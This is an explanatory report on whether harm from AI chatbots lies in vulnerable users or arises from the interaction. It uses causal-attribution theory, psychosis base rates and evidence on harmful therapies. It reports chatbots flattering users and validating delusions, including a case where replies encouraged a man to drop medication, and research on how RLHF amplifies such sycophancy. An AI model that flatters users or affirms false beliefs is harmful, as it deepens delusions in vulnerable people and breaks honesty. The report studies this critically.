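# Whether AI Harm Is a Property of the User or Arises from the Interaction

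## What it means to locate harm in the user or in the interaction

In recent years journalists, clinicians and lawyers have described users who became delusional, dependent or suicidal during long conversations with AI chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300 in which a user became highly confident of an outlandish belief. The paper uses the term "delusional spiral" for the process in which confidence in a false belief grows as the conversation goes on. People who study such harm disagree about whether it comes from a lasting trait of the users, from what the chatbot does to them, or from the two together. The answer affects how companies test their systems and who is responsible when someone gets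 hurt.

This report concerns harm that people suffer through using an AI system. Harm that one person does to another with AI, such as fraud or a cyberattack, raises different questions. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, reviewed 119 articles and found several kinds of harm: delusion, suicidal thinking, emotional dependence, withdrawal from other people, and reliance on the chatbot that weakens a person's own judgement. The evidence on the most serious outcomes is thin. Only seven of the articles dealt mainly with delusion or psychosis, and Diel and colleagues caution that press reports and lawsuits that have not gone to trial do not represent users at large or establish causes.

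The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025) reprints the opening of one of those press reports, a New York Times article about Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan. Torres began using OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2024 for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he discussed simulation theory with it, the idea that people live inside a digital copy of the world. ChatGPT told him in one reply, "This world wasn't built for you." For the next week Torres believed he was trapped in a false universe. Following the chatbot's replies, he gave up sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug, took more ketamine (a dissociative anaesthetic) and cut ties with friends and family. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality.

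The technology writer Gruber (2025) quoted this account and rejected its premise. To Gruber, a man taking sleeping pills, anti-anxiety medication and ketamine does not sound stable, and Torres was the one who brought up the simulation. Gruber does not defend ChatGPT's answers, but holds that they fed the delusions of someone already unwell and did not cause them. This suspicion is fair, but the known facts are not enough to settle it. Plenty of people take medication for sleep or anxiety without coming to doubt that the world is real, and Torres himself had used the same chatbot for months without trouble. Settling it would require knowing how that week would have gone with a chatbot that answered differently, which nobody can test.

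### Why chatbots flatter

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate the user regardless of the truth. It comes partly from training. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They use these choices to build a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people will like a given answer. Then they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference, and the adjustment strengthens the chatbot's tendency to agree.

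Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under light optimisation, agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. To see how often that condition holds, they took factual questions to which the user had attached a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring answer from a growing number of candidates made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others, so the training does not always push towards sycophancy.

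People's underlying preference for agreeable answers also looks weaker than is usually claimed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports that in three collections of human judgements, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was the correct response. Yet across 14 finished models, the share of test messages that drew agreement where correction was due ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. A contrast between a "careful" and a "flattering" system is therefore plausible.

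### Traits, states and two kinds of interaction

Psychologists argued over a version of this question long before chatbots existed. According to *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?*, early personality theorists explained behaviour by stable traits, and a crisis followed in the 1960s when measured traits turned out to predict behaviour at a given moment rather poorly. The debate produced a distinction that is useful here, between traits, which are lasting characteristics that a person carries from one situation to another, and states, which are temporary conditions such as sleeplessness or grief. In an example from *Moving From Bilingual Traits to States*, two people equally prone to anxiety can score differently on an anxiety test because one of them has had a bad morning.

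A single measurement cannot separate a person's stable traits from their temporary state, so researchers measure the same people repeatedly and treat what stays constant as trait and what varies as state. Even then, as *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* explains, the varying part mixes the effect of the situation with the person's particular reaction to it, unless the researchers know or control the situations. A psychiatrist who examines someone after a delusional episode has only one observation, made after the exposure. Vulnerability means a raised chance of harm from a given exposure, and whether that raised chance is fixed or comes and goes is part of the dispute.

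"Interaction" has two meanings, and arguments about chatbots often switch between them. In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. An hour of strong sun burns fair skin more than dark skin, so sun and skin type interact, even though the sun does not respond to skin. In conversation, interaction means that each turn shapes the next. Torres raised a suspicion, the chatbot endorsed it, and his next question started from there. Chandra and colleagues describe how this loop can turn a slight suspicion into a firm belief, and they also model the loop mathematically. Either kind of interaction can occur without the other. A chatbot that drew every user into the same loop, to the same degree, would produce conversational interaction but no statistical interaction between user and system.

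### Four risks that do not add up

The following yearly risks of serious harm per 10,000 users are hypothetical, chosen to make the statistical interaction large.

| | Careful system | Flattering system |
|---|---|---|
| Robust user | 1 | 2 |
| Vulnerable user | 5 | 30 |

The flattering system adds 1 to a robust user's risk, and vulnerability adds 4 to the risk of using a careful system. If these effects simply added to the baseline risk of 1, a vulnerable user of the flattering system would face a risk of 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The risk in the table is 30, and the extra 24 arises only when both factors are present.

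Suppose 30 of 10,000 vulnerable users of the flattering system come to harm. Switching them to the careful system would reduce that number to 5, preventing 25 of the 30 cases, or 83%. Keeping the flattering system but removing the vulnerability would reduce it to 2, preventing 28 cases, or 93%. These percentages can't be shares of blame, because they add up to 176%. The total exceeds 100% because cases that need both factors disappear when either is removed, so both calculations count them. Pearce and Greenland (2022) make the same observation in *On the evolution of concepts*, using an example in which smoking and another exposure jointly cause 21 of 35 cases. Removing smoking alone prevents those 21 as well as the cases due to smoking by itself.

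Any rule for dividing the surplus would be arbitrary. An even split, for instance, would attribute 16 of the 30 cases to the user's vulnerability and 13 to the system, while the remaining case would have happened anyway. No observation of the users or the system would favour this split over any other.

### Lewontin on dividing up causes

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the general form of this argument in 1974, against attempts to say how much of a human characteristic is due to genes and how much to environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006, a reprint of the 1974 paper) uses the example of two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

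Scientists usually get round the difficulty with the analysis of variance. They stop asking what produced one individual's result and ask what goes with the differences between individuals. In Lewontin's notation, where Y is an individual's score and μ the population average,

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e.

G is the average score of everyone with the same genes, E the average of everyone in the same environment, GE the part that the two averages together leave unexplained because genes and environment interact, and e the individual remainder. Put "kind of user" for genes and "kind of system" for environment, and the equation fits chatbots. Lewontin's objection is that every average in it depends on who happens to be in the population. The four risks in the table show how much this matters. Holding them fixed, and supposing that vulnerable and robust users choose systems in the same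 proportions, one can calculate what goes with the variation in risk in three different populations:

| Population | Kind of user | Kind of system | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half vulnerable, half using the flattering system | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Half vulnerable, nine in ten using the flattering system | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Nine in ten vulnerable, half using the flattering system | 14% | 78% | 8% |

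An analyst studying a country where almost everyone used the flattering system would attribute risk overwhelmingly to the user. A colleague at a psychiatric clinic where almost everyone was vulnerable would attribute it mostly to the system. Both would have described the variation in risk correctly, but neither could infer from it what the system does to a given person. The interaction would also barely appear in either report, even though the same risk of 30 is present in every population.

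Such percentages also don't show what a remedy would achieve. Lewontin points out that a trait can be entirely heritable in a population, in the statistical sense, and still change completely with a simple change in the environment. Otherwise, all inborn disorders of metabolism would be incurable. Likewise, if every chatbot on the market flattered its users, all of the variation in risk would come from differences between users, but a careful system would still prevent 25 of every 30 cases among vulnerable users.

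Users and systems probably do not pair up at random. Lewontin mentions animals that seek out the habitat that suits their genes, and people whom others treat differently because of their genes. Something similar happens with chatbots. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, undue agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of about 7 percentage points. Without any profile, the models unduly agreed with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of the most open messages. The personas were synthetic and each test involved a single reply, so the figures do not measure how often this happens to real users. They do mean that the "kind of system" a person faces depends partly on that person.

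Lewontin grants an exception for cases where the effects of two causes add up exactly. Each cause then has the same effect whatever the level of the other, and a result from one population carries over to the next. If the fourth risk in the table had been 6 instead of 30, a careful system would have prevented one case in six, removing the vulnerability would have prevented four, and one would have remained, so the shares would have come to 100%. Whether "how much is due to the user?" has an answer therefore depends on whether the effects add, which is a matter of fact.

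Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's examples for conflating effects observed in groups with the measurable factors behind them. The table above has the same problem. "Vulnerable" only names people who fare worse and doesn't identify the cause, which could be an old diagnosis or a week without sleep.

### Rothman's component causes

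Under one epidemiological model of causation, the percentages attributed to different causes can be expected to overlap. The *Educational note* on types of causes reproduces Kenneth Rothman's broad 1976 definition of a cause as any occurrence or condition that starts or allows the chain of events leading to the effect, alone or with other causes. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions, none superfluous, that inevitably produces the effect. Each condition in the set is a component cause. Contaminated water, for example, causes cholera only in people in whom the other components are present. A disease may have several sufficient causes, each with its own components.

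Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. Among those who do both, smoking accounts for 75% of cases and drinking for 67%. Because a case can have more than one cause, such shares can add up to more than 100%, and their sum has no upper limit. Rothman and Greenland use this against critics of an estimate that 40% of cancer came from exposures at work. The critics had added up the percentages for smoking, diet and alcohol and concluded that too little was left over for work.

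They also describe two farmers whose hens develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains, sees yellow shanks in only one, and calls the condition genetic. The other keeps only the susceptible strain, varies the feed, and blames the diet. A psychiatrist who compares patients and an engineer who compares chatbots can likewise each attribute harm to whichever factor they compare.

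The strength of a cause likewise depends on how common its complement is. In the four-risk example, the flattering system's complement is user vulnerability. Moving everyone from the careful system to the flattering one adds about 1.2 cases per 10,000 if one user in a hundred is vulnerable, and about 5.8 if one in five is.

Gruber distinguishes feeding a delusion from causing it, but a chatbot that only feeds a delusion can still be a cause of what the user does. Rothman and Greenland define a cause of an event as anything without which, with other conditions fixed, the event would not have happened or would have happened later. By that definition, if Torres would not have stopped his medication and cut off his family that week without ChatGPT's replies, the replies were a cause of his doing so, however unwell he already was. If Gruber is right about his earlier condition, it was another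 cause, but that does not make the replies any less of one. The conversation may also have changed his condition. If Torres lost sleep because he gave up the pills, the chatbot's advice helped to produce a state that made him easier to harm.

The question "What percentage of the harm is due to the user?" may therefore have no answer, and it has none when the two factors interact as they do in the table. We can answer "What happens if we change the system?" if we make the question specific enough. According to *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a well-defined causal question specifies the intervention, the population, the comparison and the outcome. For chatbots, that means stating which behaviour changes, for which users, compared with which existing system, and which harm is counted. In the example, replacing the flattering system with the careful one lowers the risk from 2 to 1 for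 robust users and from 30 to 5 for vulnerable users, whatever the mix of users.

The dispute about chatbots is then over what the four real numbers are. Those who locate the harm in the user expect risk to vary much more from person to person than from system to system, mainly because some people have a lasting vulnerability. Others regard the harm as iatrogenic, the medical word for damage done by a treatment, and expect a flattering chatbot to raise the risk substantially even for people with no known weakness. In a third view, which psychiatrists know from diathesis-stress models, most of the harm occurs when a predisposed person has a harmful exposure, and much less occurs when only one of the two is present.

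## The view that some users are prone to harm

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of this view in August 2025. OpenAI had just upset many users by withdrawing an older model, and Altman wrote on X about how attached some of them had become to it. He said most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play, but "a small percentage cannot". In the same post, quoted at length in Mint's *Sam Altman warns some ChatGPT users are using AI in ‘self-destructive ways’* (2025), he wrote that OpenAI does not want its AI to reinforce the delusions of a user "in a mentally fragile state", and that the company feels responsible for how it introduces technology with new risks.

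Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually with delusions, hallucinations or disordered thinking. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, doubts that a chatbot is likely to induce it in someone with no genetic, social or other risk factors (Hart, 2025, *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*). In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), Torous says he expected a wave of patients when the press began to write about "AI psychosis", but it never came. He calls cases in which a chatbot sets off psychosis in a person with no history of it "very rare".

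Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, has treated 12 inpatients whose psychotic episodes followed obsessive chatbot use. Many of them had risk factors such as mental illness, substance use, pregnancy or infection. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, he says, "A.I. isn't causing psychosis. People come in with vulnerabilities." But he adds that chatbots make the illness come on faster and more severely.

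### How many users would fall ill anyway

The simplest argument for this view is that so many people use chatbots without harm. ChatGPT had 700 million users in July 2025, according to Buck and Maheux's *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026). The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. OpenAI estimates that a fraction of one percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania. If talking to a chatbot were enough to make a person delusional, these numbers would be much larger.

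Exposure alone is therefore not enough to produce harm, but it may still be a cause. Sakata himself compares chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer but do not give it to every smoker. Many of the 700 million users also make only brief requests, such as asking for a recipe. Torous associates harm with conversations of thousands of messages, and in Buck and Maheux's survey of Americans aged 18 to 25, only 13.4% of those who had used generative AI did so several times a day.

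A better argument starts from how often psychosis occurs without chatbots. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of first episodes among people aged 18 to 64. They arrived at 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7. That is about one person in 3,800 each year. If 700 million users run the same risk, and chatbots have no effect whatever, the number of first episodes to expect in a year is

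700,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 186,000,

or about 510 a day. The confidence interval allows anything from 154,000 to 222,000.

The result depends heavily on where the users live. Jongsma, Gayer-Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, counted first episodes of psychosis in 17 areas of Europe and Brazil. After adjusting for age, sex and ethnic minority status, they still found almost eight times as many per head in Paris as in Santiago, Spain. *The incidence of non-affective psychotic disorders in low and middle-income countries* reports rates for all psychotic disorders ranging from 15.8 in São Paulo to 45.9 in Chengalpattu, India.

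| Rate applied to all users | Cases per 100,000 a year | First episodes expected among 700 million |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | 15.8 | 111,000 |
| 17 areas of Europe and Brazil | 21.4 | 150,000 |
| Pooled international estimate | 26.6 | 186,000 |
| Chengalpattu | 45.9 | 321,000 |

Risk also varies with age. *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide* (Solmi, Radua and colleagues, 2021) found that schizophrenia and related disorders begin most often at about 20, with a median of 25, and that 47.8% of cases start before 25. In the 17 areas, the yearly rate of first episodes among people aged 18 to 24 was 61.0 per 100,000 for men and 27.0 for women. At those rates, a hundred million users of that age, half of them men, would have about 44,000 first episodes a year. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* points out that people also use generative AI most at these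 ages.

Some of these people will be using a chatbot heavily when they fall ill. If only one user in a hundred talks to it for hours every day, and such users have an average risk, about 1,860 of them would have a first episode each year by coincidence alone. That is several times the almost 300 cases that the Human Line Project had collected by early 2026. Growth in the number of users would also add coincidental cases. Reports of "spiritual delusions" rose in April and May 2025, and the writer Masley observes that ChatGPT's weekly users doubled at about that time, which would have doubled the number of delusion-prone users.

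So many people develop psychosis without chatbots that case reports can't show whether chatbots raise the rate, and this large background would also hide a real effect. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* estimates the yearly incidence of AI psychosis at between 1 in 100,000 on a strict definition and 1 in 10,000 on a loose one. Among 700 million people, that would be 7,000 to 70,000 cases a year. An increase of 7,000 would be too small to detect given the uncertainty in the background rate.

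The same arithmetic weakens Torous's observation about his clinic. A psychiatric service for half a million adults would typically see about 133 first episodes a year, give or take a dozen by chance. On the strict estimate, chatbots would add 5, which no clinician would notice. On the loose estimate, they would add 50, and somebody should have noticed if those people came to hospital. The lack of a noticeable increase is therefore decent evidence against a large rise in hospital cases but very weak evidence against a small one.

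First episodes may also be the wrong thing to count. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, told Hart that the reported cases consist mainly of delusions, without the other symptoms of psychosis. A psychiatry resident who had written sceptically about the subject conceded, in a comment on *Folie a Machine*, that the usual examples are not the patients one would expect to see in a clinic. If the cases were ordinary first episodes that happened to involve a chatbot, their ages should follow the usual pattern, with a cluster in the early twenties. Eugene Torres, the Manhattan accountant, was 42, which is late for schizophrenia but not for the brief psychotic disorders, which have a median onset of 35 in Solmi and colleagues' data. One person's age can't settle the question, but the ages of several hundred would help. The calculation would need different background rates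 for suicide and emotional dependence.

### Who turns to chatbots

People who are already becoming ill may use chatbots more. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania and do not cause it. Sarma says in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that heavy chatbot use could be a symptom in the same way. Epidemiologists call this reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause.

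Two surveys suggest that some users are prone to harm. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents in the spring and autumn of 2022. Anxiety and depression in spring predicted dependence on AI in autumn, but dependence in spring did not predict anxiety or depression in autumn. Anxious or depressed adolescents used AI to escape their problems and for company, and these motives accounted for part of the link. However, the spring round took place before ChatGPT was released, and "AI" included voice assistants that do simple tasks such as setting timers. Huang and colleagues also did not ask about psychosis.

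Buck and Maheux screened 952 young Americans for psychosis risk. The 21-item questionnaire covered unusual experiences like those people report in the months before a first psychotic episode, and how distressing these were. High scorers were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI. Among those who had tried it, however, 22.0% of high scorers used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of low scorers, and high scorers had about three times the odds of regarding it as a therapist.

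A simple comparison of heavy and light users would be misleading, because high scorers made up 47% of the people who used AI several times a day and 26% of the rest. If all first episodes occurred among high scorers, the heavy users would fall ill about 1.8 times as often as the others even if chatbots had no effect. But the survey covered a single point in time, so it cannot rule out that heavy use raised some people's scores.

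Reverse causation does not rule out harm once the conversation has begun. A man may start using a chatbot heavily because he is growing suspicious, and its answers may then make him more suspicious. Sarma allows that chatbot use might cause a person who was always going to fall ill to do so sooner or more severely. To find out, he and colleagues at Stanford planned to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Researchers can at least use records that predate the heavy use to establish whether the illness or the use came first.

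### Radio, television and chatbots

Psychiatrists saw delusions about technology long before chatbots existed. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who believe that the government has hacked their phone, that a surgeon implanted a tracking device, or that their whole life is a television show with actors for neighbours. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) argues that chatbots are another example of the same pattern, in which people with psychosis have always drawn on the books, films and machines around them while the underlying illness stays the same. Torous makes the same point by asking whether anyone would reasonably say that television causes psychosis.

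This is a convincing account of what delusions are about. A patient who would once have received messages from the radio may now receive them from ChatGPT, and the change of subject does not mean that there are more patients. But the comparison fails on whether the interaction contributes to harm, because a radio does not answer, whereas a chatbot has replied to a user's suspicions with advice about ketamine. Torous acknowledges that he can tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, but cannot say that of a chatbot. Carlbring and Andersson also grant that interactivity may change the risk. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose that a chatbot may help to build the delusion by taking over the user's language, adding personal detail and confirming the result.

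### Protecting fragile users and excusing the system

Some people who see certain users as fragile call for finding and protecting them, as Altman does in his post. Others argue that because the user's condition caused the harm, the system did not. OpenAI argued along these lines in court after the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, sued the company.

The two conclusions depend on different facts. In the previous section's hypothetical table, a vulnerable user's risk was 5 with the careful system and 30 with the flattering one. The exculpating argument works only if these two numbers are nearly equal in reality, so that the person would have been harmed anyway. The protective argument works only if they differ, because shielding people from something that does not affect them is pointless. A company that says its product must not reinforce delusions has accepted that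 it can. The company may still deny fault, for example because it could not have foreseen the harm, but that is a claim about blame, not about whether the product contributed to the harm.

Torous gives an example of each situation. In the first, someone who is developing schizophrenia comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The illness would probably develop without the chatbot. In the second, a patient who has been managing a mental illness well begins a make-believe romance with a chatbot, loses more and more sleep by staying up all night, and withdraws from other people. Both patients have a diagnosis or soon will, but the diagnosis is a reason not to blame the chatbot only in the first case.

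The protective version is hard to apply because it is difficult to find the people who need protecting. PC Gamer's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says some folk are using AI in self-destructive* objects that Altman's promise assumes AI can recognise a fragile user. The group may not be small, since clinicians interviewed by the New York Times cited studies in which 5% to 15% of the population were prone to delusional thinking. The same share of ChatGPT's 700 million users would be 35 to 105 million people.

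Even a proper questionnaire would select far too many people. Buck and Maheux's cut-off selected 28% of their sample. At the rates found in Europe and Brazil, about 44 in 100,000 people aged 18 to 24 have a first episode each year. If all of them came from the selected 28%, about one selected person in 640 would fall ill within the year. A company that restricted its chatbot for everyone selected would inconvenience 639 people for each one it might help, so it would do better to choose safeguards it can apply to all users.

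### Whether anyone can test for a latent weakness

Some of the people in press reports had no psychiatric diagnosis. According to Hart, clinicians answer that these people may have had undetected risk factors, and Torous remarks that people may not know they carry such a risk. This explanation is reasonable for any one case. People having a first episode have no earlier episodes to diagnose, so the lack of a diagnosis proves little. In the European and Brazilian study, patients had typically had psychotic symptoms for eight weeks before they reached specialist care, and a quarter had had them for 35 weeks or more.

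The view that some users are prone to harm is much less satisfactory as a general rule. If doctors infer the vulnerability from the breakdown, no case could count against the claim that only vulnerable people are harmed. The list of risk factors is also so long that most people will have one at some point. López González describes a woman treated for psychosis after she became convinced, with a chatbot's encouragement, that she could reach her dead brother. She had no history of psychosis, but her doctors did find risk factors: lack of sleep, a prescribed stimulant and a leaning towards magical thinking. Only the magical thinking looks like a lasting trait. Lack of sleep can result from talking to a chatbot all night, as Torous acknowledges, so counting it as a weakness the user already had may get the order of events backwards.

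Defenders of the view have a good reply, which is that the diathesis, or predisposition, can be measured before the exposure. Psychiatrists already do something similar. Solmi and colleagues cite a 25% chance of psychosis within three years for young people with mild symptoms and declining functioning. At the rates above, the chance for 18-to-24-year-olds in general would be about 0.13%. Assessment can therefore predict psychosis, but it misses some people. *Can We Predict Psychosis Outside the Clinical High-Risk State?* pooled 11 studies of 2,519 people whom clinicians had assessed and found not to be at high risk. They still developed psychosis at a rate of 4.9 per 1,000 person-years, about 18 times the international average, presumably because few people are assessed unless something is already wrong.

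A measure of vulnerability to chatbot harm would have to predict more than psychosis. Researchers would recruit a large group of people before they became heavy users and record their family history, earlier symptoms and the traits that Ragy Girgis of Columbia University suspects matter, such as social awkwardness and an overactive fantasy life. They would decide in advance what score counts as vulnerable. Then they would follow everyone, including people who used a more careful chatbot or none, and clinicians who did not know the scores would judge the outcomes.

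If the view is right, low scorers who talk to a flattering chatbot for months should fall ill no more often than low scorers who don't. A clearly higher rate among those who do would refute the view, even if someone later found a hidden weakness in each case. Among high scorers, a higher rate with the flattering system would support protecting them, while equal rates with every system would support the exculpating argument. The score would also have to remain predictive over time. If a score from two years earlier predicts harm as well as one from last week, the vulnerability is a trait. If only last week's score predicts it, researchers have measured a temporary state, and Altman's "small percentage" would consist of different people from month to month.

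Such a study would have to be very large. At the background rate, 100,000 people aged 18 to 24 would have only about 44 first episodes in a year, too few to compare several groups. Researchers would need either several hundred thousand participants or a milder, more common outcome, such as growing confidence in a false belief.

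## The view that the system causes harm, as a treatment can

A study like that would examine a chatbot the way medicine examines a drug, by comparing people who take it with similar people who do not. Those who blame the system think the analogy fits because treatments sometimes make people ill, which doctors call iatrogenesis. In healthcare the word has become a synonym for doctors' errors, according to BJGP Life's *Ivan Illich's Medical Nemesis at 50*, but a treatment can do harm without anyone making a mistake. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee causes iatrogenic harm, and so does a doctor who correctly prescribes an antibiotic that upsets the patient's gut.

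On this view, an antibiotic is the better model for chatbots because it can cause harm while working as intended. When a chatbot leads a user into a delusion, the harm comes from the warmth, attentiveness and agreeableness that its developers trained it to show.

### Illich's three kinds of iatrogenesis

The priest and social critic Ivan Illich gave the word "iatrogenesis" its widest meaning in *Medical Nemesis* (1975), where he distinguished three kinds. Clinical iatrogenesis covers every illness or injury that remedies, doctors or hospitals cause. Social iatrogenesis is the damage medicine does through its place in society, for instance by turning people into consumers of treatment. Cultural iatrogenesis is the loss of people's own ways of dealing with pain, weakness and death.

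Illich reported that one in five patients admitted to a typical research hospital acquired an iatrogenic disease, and that one in thirty of these cases ended in death. He argued that most of the damage occurred in the ordinary practice of well-trained people who followed the accepted judgement of their profession. He also described how the industry defended itself, citing a drug company's information sheet that called iatrogenic disease "almost always of neurotic origin". The previous section describes a similar defence of AI, made half a century later, which attributes the harm to the user's psychiatric history.

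Much of the book goes too far. Illich claimed that medical treatment had never contributed significantly to longer life, although he credited the new drugs with cutting deaths from pneumonia by 5 to 8 percent a year. His three kinds of harm do not depend on that claim, and each has a plausible counterpart in chatbot use. The harm is clinical if a reply confirms a delusion, social if people learn to bring every worry to a commercial product, and cultural if they then lose the ability to bear a worry alone or take it to a friend. Cultural harm would be the hardest to detect, because it might affect nearly everyone, leaving researchers no unaffected group for comparison.

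### Debriefing after an accident

Illich attacked medicine as an institution. Psychologists have asked the narrower question of which treatments leave patients worse off. In 2007 Scott Lilienfeld published a list of potentially harmful therapies that included debriefing after trauma. The evidence against some of these therapies is good, but for many the statistics are ambiguous.

In a debriefing, a counsellor takes people through what happened to them and how they felt about it, usually soon after the event. The aim is to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people keep reliving the event, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly on edge. Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, recruited 133 adults with burns and randomly assigned them to a debriefing, alone or as a couple, or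 to no intervention. An assessor interviewed 110 of them three and 13 months later, without knowing who had been debriefed. At 13 months, 16 people in the debriefed group (26%) had PTSD, compared with four (9%) in the control group.

If debriefing accounted for the whole gap, about ten of those 16 people would not have developed PTSD if they had not been debriefed, but nobody could say which ten. All 16 had been hurt badly enough to explain the disorder, so a review of their case notes would never have identified the treatment as the cause. The same problem arises with a chatbot user who turns out to have risk factors for psychosis.

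However, the gap may well overstate the damage. The debriefed group happened to start with more severe burns and higher scores on the initial questionnaires, both of which were associated with a poorer outcome. With only 20 cases of PTSD in total, this imbalance can affect the result.

*Psychological debriefing for road traffic accident victims* (2000) reports another trial, which followed people admitted to hospital after a crash. Three years later, those who had been debriefed had more psychiatric symptoms, pain, money problems and fear of travelling as a passenger than those who had not. The harm was greatest among people who had been very troubled at the start by unwanted memories and the effort to avoid them. Those in this group who had a debriefing stayed ill, while the others recovered.

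In *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, researchers assigned 236 adults to an emotional debriefing, an educational one, or none. Overall, the groups did not differ in PTSD symptoms. But among people who were most on edge at the start, those given the emotional debriefing had more symptoms at six weeks than the controls. Subgroup findings are often flukes, and this one would be weak evidence alone, but it fits with the result for road accidents.

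Symptoms fell over time in all three groups of that trial. A counsellor who saw only the debriefed patients would have seen most of them improve, and could have sincerely believed that the sessions were working. A company that judges its chatbot by whether users feel better afterwards has the same problem, because it has no untreated group for comparison.

It is less clear why talking should make anyone worse. *Do no harm*, an article about mental health programmes in schools, speculates that such programmes may encourage teenagers to ruminate, or to adopt a label such as "I have anxiety" and then avoid whatever makes them anxious. If this is right, a chatbot that will discuss the same fear at any hour, for as long as the user wants, makes it easy to ruminate. Diel and colleagues found a related worry in the literature on chatbots, that agreeable replies may strengthen a user's identity as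 a patient when the aim should be to reduce the symptoms.

### Teenagers who reward each other's talk

Debriefing follows a set procedure, whereas a chatbot's replies depend on what the user has said. In this respect, the research on group programmes for delinquent teenagers is a closer parallel.

Researchers first observed the mechanism among friends. For *Deviancy training in male adolescent friendships* (1996), they filmed 186 boys aged 13 and 14 talking with a friend. They coded each topic as normal or rule-breaking, and each reaction of the listener as a laugh or a pause. Boys talked more about breaking rules when their friends reacted positively more often. In pairs where the police had arrested both boys, laughter and rule-breaking talk each led to more of the other. In the other pairs, laughter went with normal talk. Pairs who laughed at talk of breaking rules reported more delinquency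 over the next two years, even after the researchers accounted for the boys' earlier delinquency. This process is called deviancy training, although the training is unintentional.

In *When interventions harm*, Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999) argued from two controlled studies that programmes which put troubled teenagers together could set off the same process. The first study, the Adolescent Transitions Program, offered group sessions to parents, teenagers or both. A year later, teachers reported more problem behaviour among teenagers who had attended the sessions for teenagers than among the controls. The second, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, began in 1939. It matched boys in pairs and gave one of each pair mentoring, tutoring and other help. The two groups looked alike soon after the programme ended, but some 30 years later the boys who had received help had worse outcomes, and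 those sent to summer camp had done worse than their matched controls.

A chatbot that agrees with everything does much of what the laughing friend did. If it responds with interest and approval when a user voices a strange belief, the user has a reason to voice it again and take it further, even if the chatbot never argues for it. The influence also runs both ways, as it did between the boys. Users' approval trains the chatbot to be agreeable, and the chatbot's approval then encourages the user. A thoroughly sycophantic chatbot is more worrying than the boys because it would encourage the user in any direction, whereas the boys had tastes of their own and most pairs laughed at harmless things.

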